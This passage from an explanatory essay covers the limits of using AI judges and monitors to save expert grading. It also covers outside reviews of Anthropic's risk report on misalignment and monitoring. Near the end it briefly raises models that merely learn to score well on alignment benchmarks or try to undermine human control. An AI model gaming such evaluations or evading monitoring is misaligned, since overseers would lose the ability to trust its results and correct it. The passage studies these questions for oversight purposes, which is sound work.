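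Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section of about two pages titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The reviewer is from the same family as the models being assessed, so its approval is weak evidence. Criticism from it would be worth taking seriously, just as a skating judge's low mark for a compatriot is more informative than a high one.

### How much expert checking a judge can save

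Evaluating a judge or monitor requires comparing its verdicts with trusted ones. Trusted verdicts are expensive, so researchers hope to collect a few and use them to correct many cheap ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much this can save.

Dorner and colleagues first showed that even an accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Candidate A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and candidate B gets those 80 and 15 others right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95. They proved that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if the candidates get right every question that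 the judge gets right. The effect was milder with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the knowledge test MMLU, supplied the key for ten leading models, it scrambled their order but didn't fully reverse it.

A judge model can agree closely with experts and still favor some models over others. A judge that is correct 95% of the time can still score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 10 points apart.

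The standard correction is similar to what Zitzewitz proposed for sports judges. Suppose a judge model passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, graded by both the judge and experts, the judge passes 91% and the experts 85%. The judge seems to be 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 84%. This estimate is right on average, but its precision is limited because the 6-point correction comes from only 200 answers.

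Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using random samples of yes-or-no marks can stretch the expert verdicts by more than a factor of

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then prove that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the candidate succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2. An organiser who would need 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge model still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge marks millions of answers.

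An example shows why the limit is so low. A candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes, passing 5 of the 10 wrong answers and failing 5 right ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but half of its failing marks are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.20, and the organiser still needs about 800 of the 1,000 expert verdicts. If the judge instead caught all 10 wrong answers and failed 10 right ones, the organiser would need about 560. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but the organiser would still need all 1,000 verdicts.

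On MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2, often far below, unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit loosens when the judge is better than the candidate. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by up to a factor of 4. The limit also loosens when answers are much easier to check than to produce, as with some mathematical proofs and perhaps some kinds of monitoring. But a developer's newest model is often its best, and then the developer has no judge of its own that is clearly better than the candidate.

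Correction can still save money on the judges themselves. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines picking the best few candidates from a list. A corrected cheap judge cost less than a frontier judge that found the same share of the best candidates. The frontier judge could find all of them for about $0.42.

### Auditing judges without a control score

Gymnastics evaluates its judges against a control score, but many users of judge models have nothing comparable. DeShong and colleagues therefore set up a six-stage test of judges for the dental hygiene coach. The first five stages are deciding what to measure, checking the judges' output for missing or unusable marks, comparing candidate judges with commercial ones, testing for affiliation bias, and checking whether the choice of coach depends on the choice of judge. Experts grade the answers only in the sixth.

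The early stages revealed that some of the coaches' answers had been cut off partway, and that one commercial judge reported false statements that no other judge could find. But a candidate judge passes the comparison stage if its agreement with the commercial judges isn't detectably different from their agreement with each other. A candidate is more likely to pass if the sample is small or if all the judges share a bias. The researchers say that only expert grading can settle whether the marks are accurate, and they had not yet done it.

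Developers' claims about their own monitoring need an outside audit too. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section of the August 2026 report, using only the report's internal version. Misalignment here means that models act on aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

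Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a fair reader who saw only the public version would have come away with too favourable a view.

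For a later review, Anthropic gave METR greater access, with extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, outsiders couldn't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

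The reviewers may have affiliations of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier companies give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. The critical review of Anthropic's monitoring came out a month later. This counts somewhat against the charge, but a reviewer with friends at a company can criticise it and still be gentler than a stranger would be.

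Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself so that standards can develop around it. Zitzewitz made much the same case for publishing skating judges' marks.
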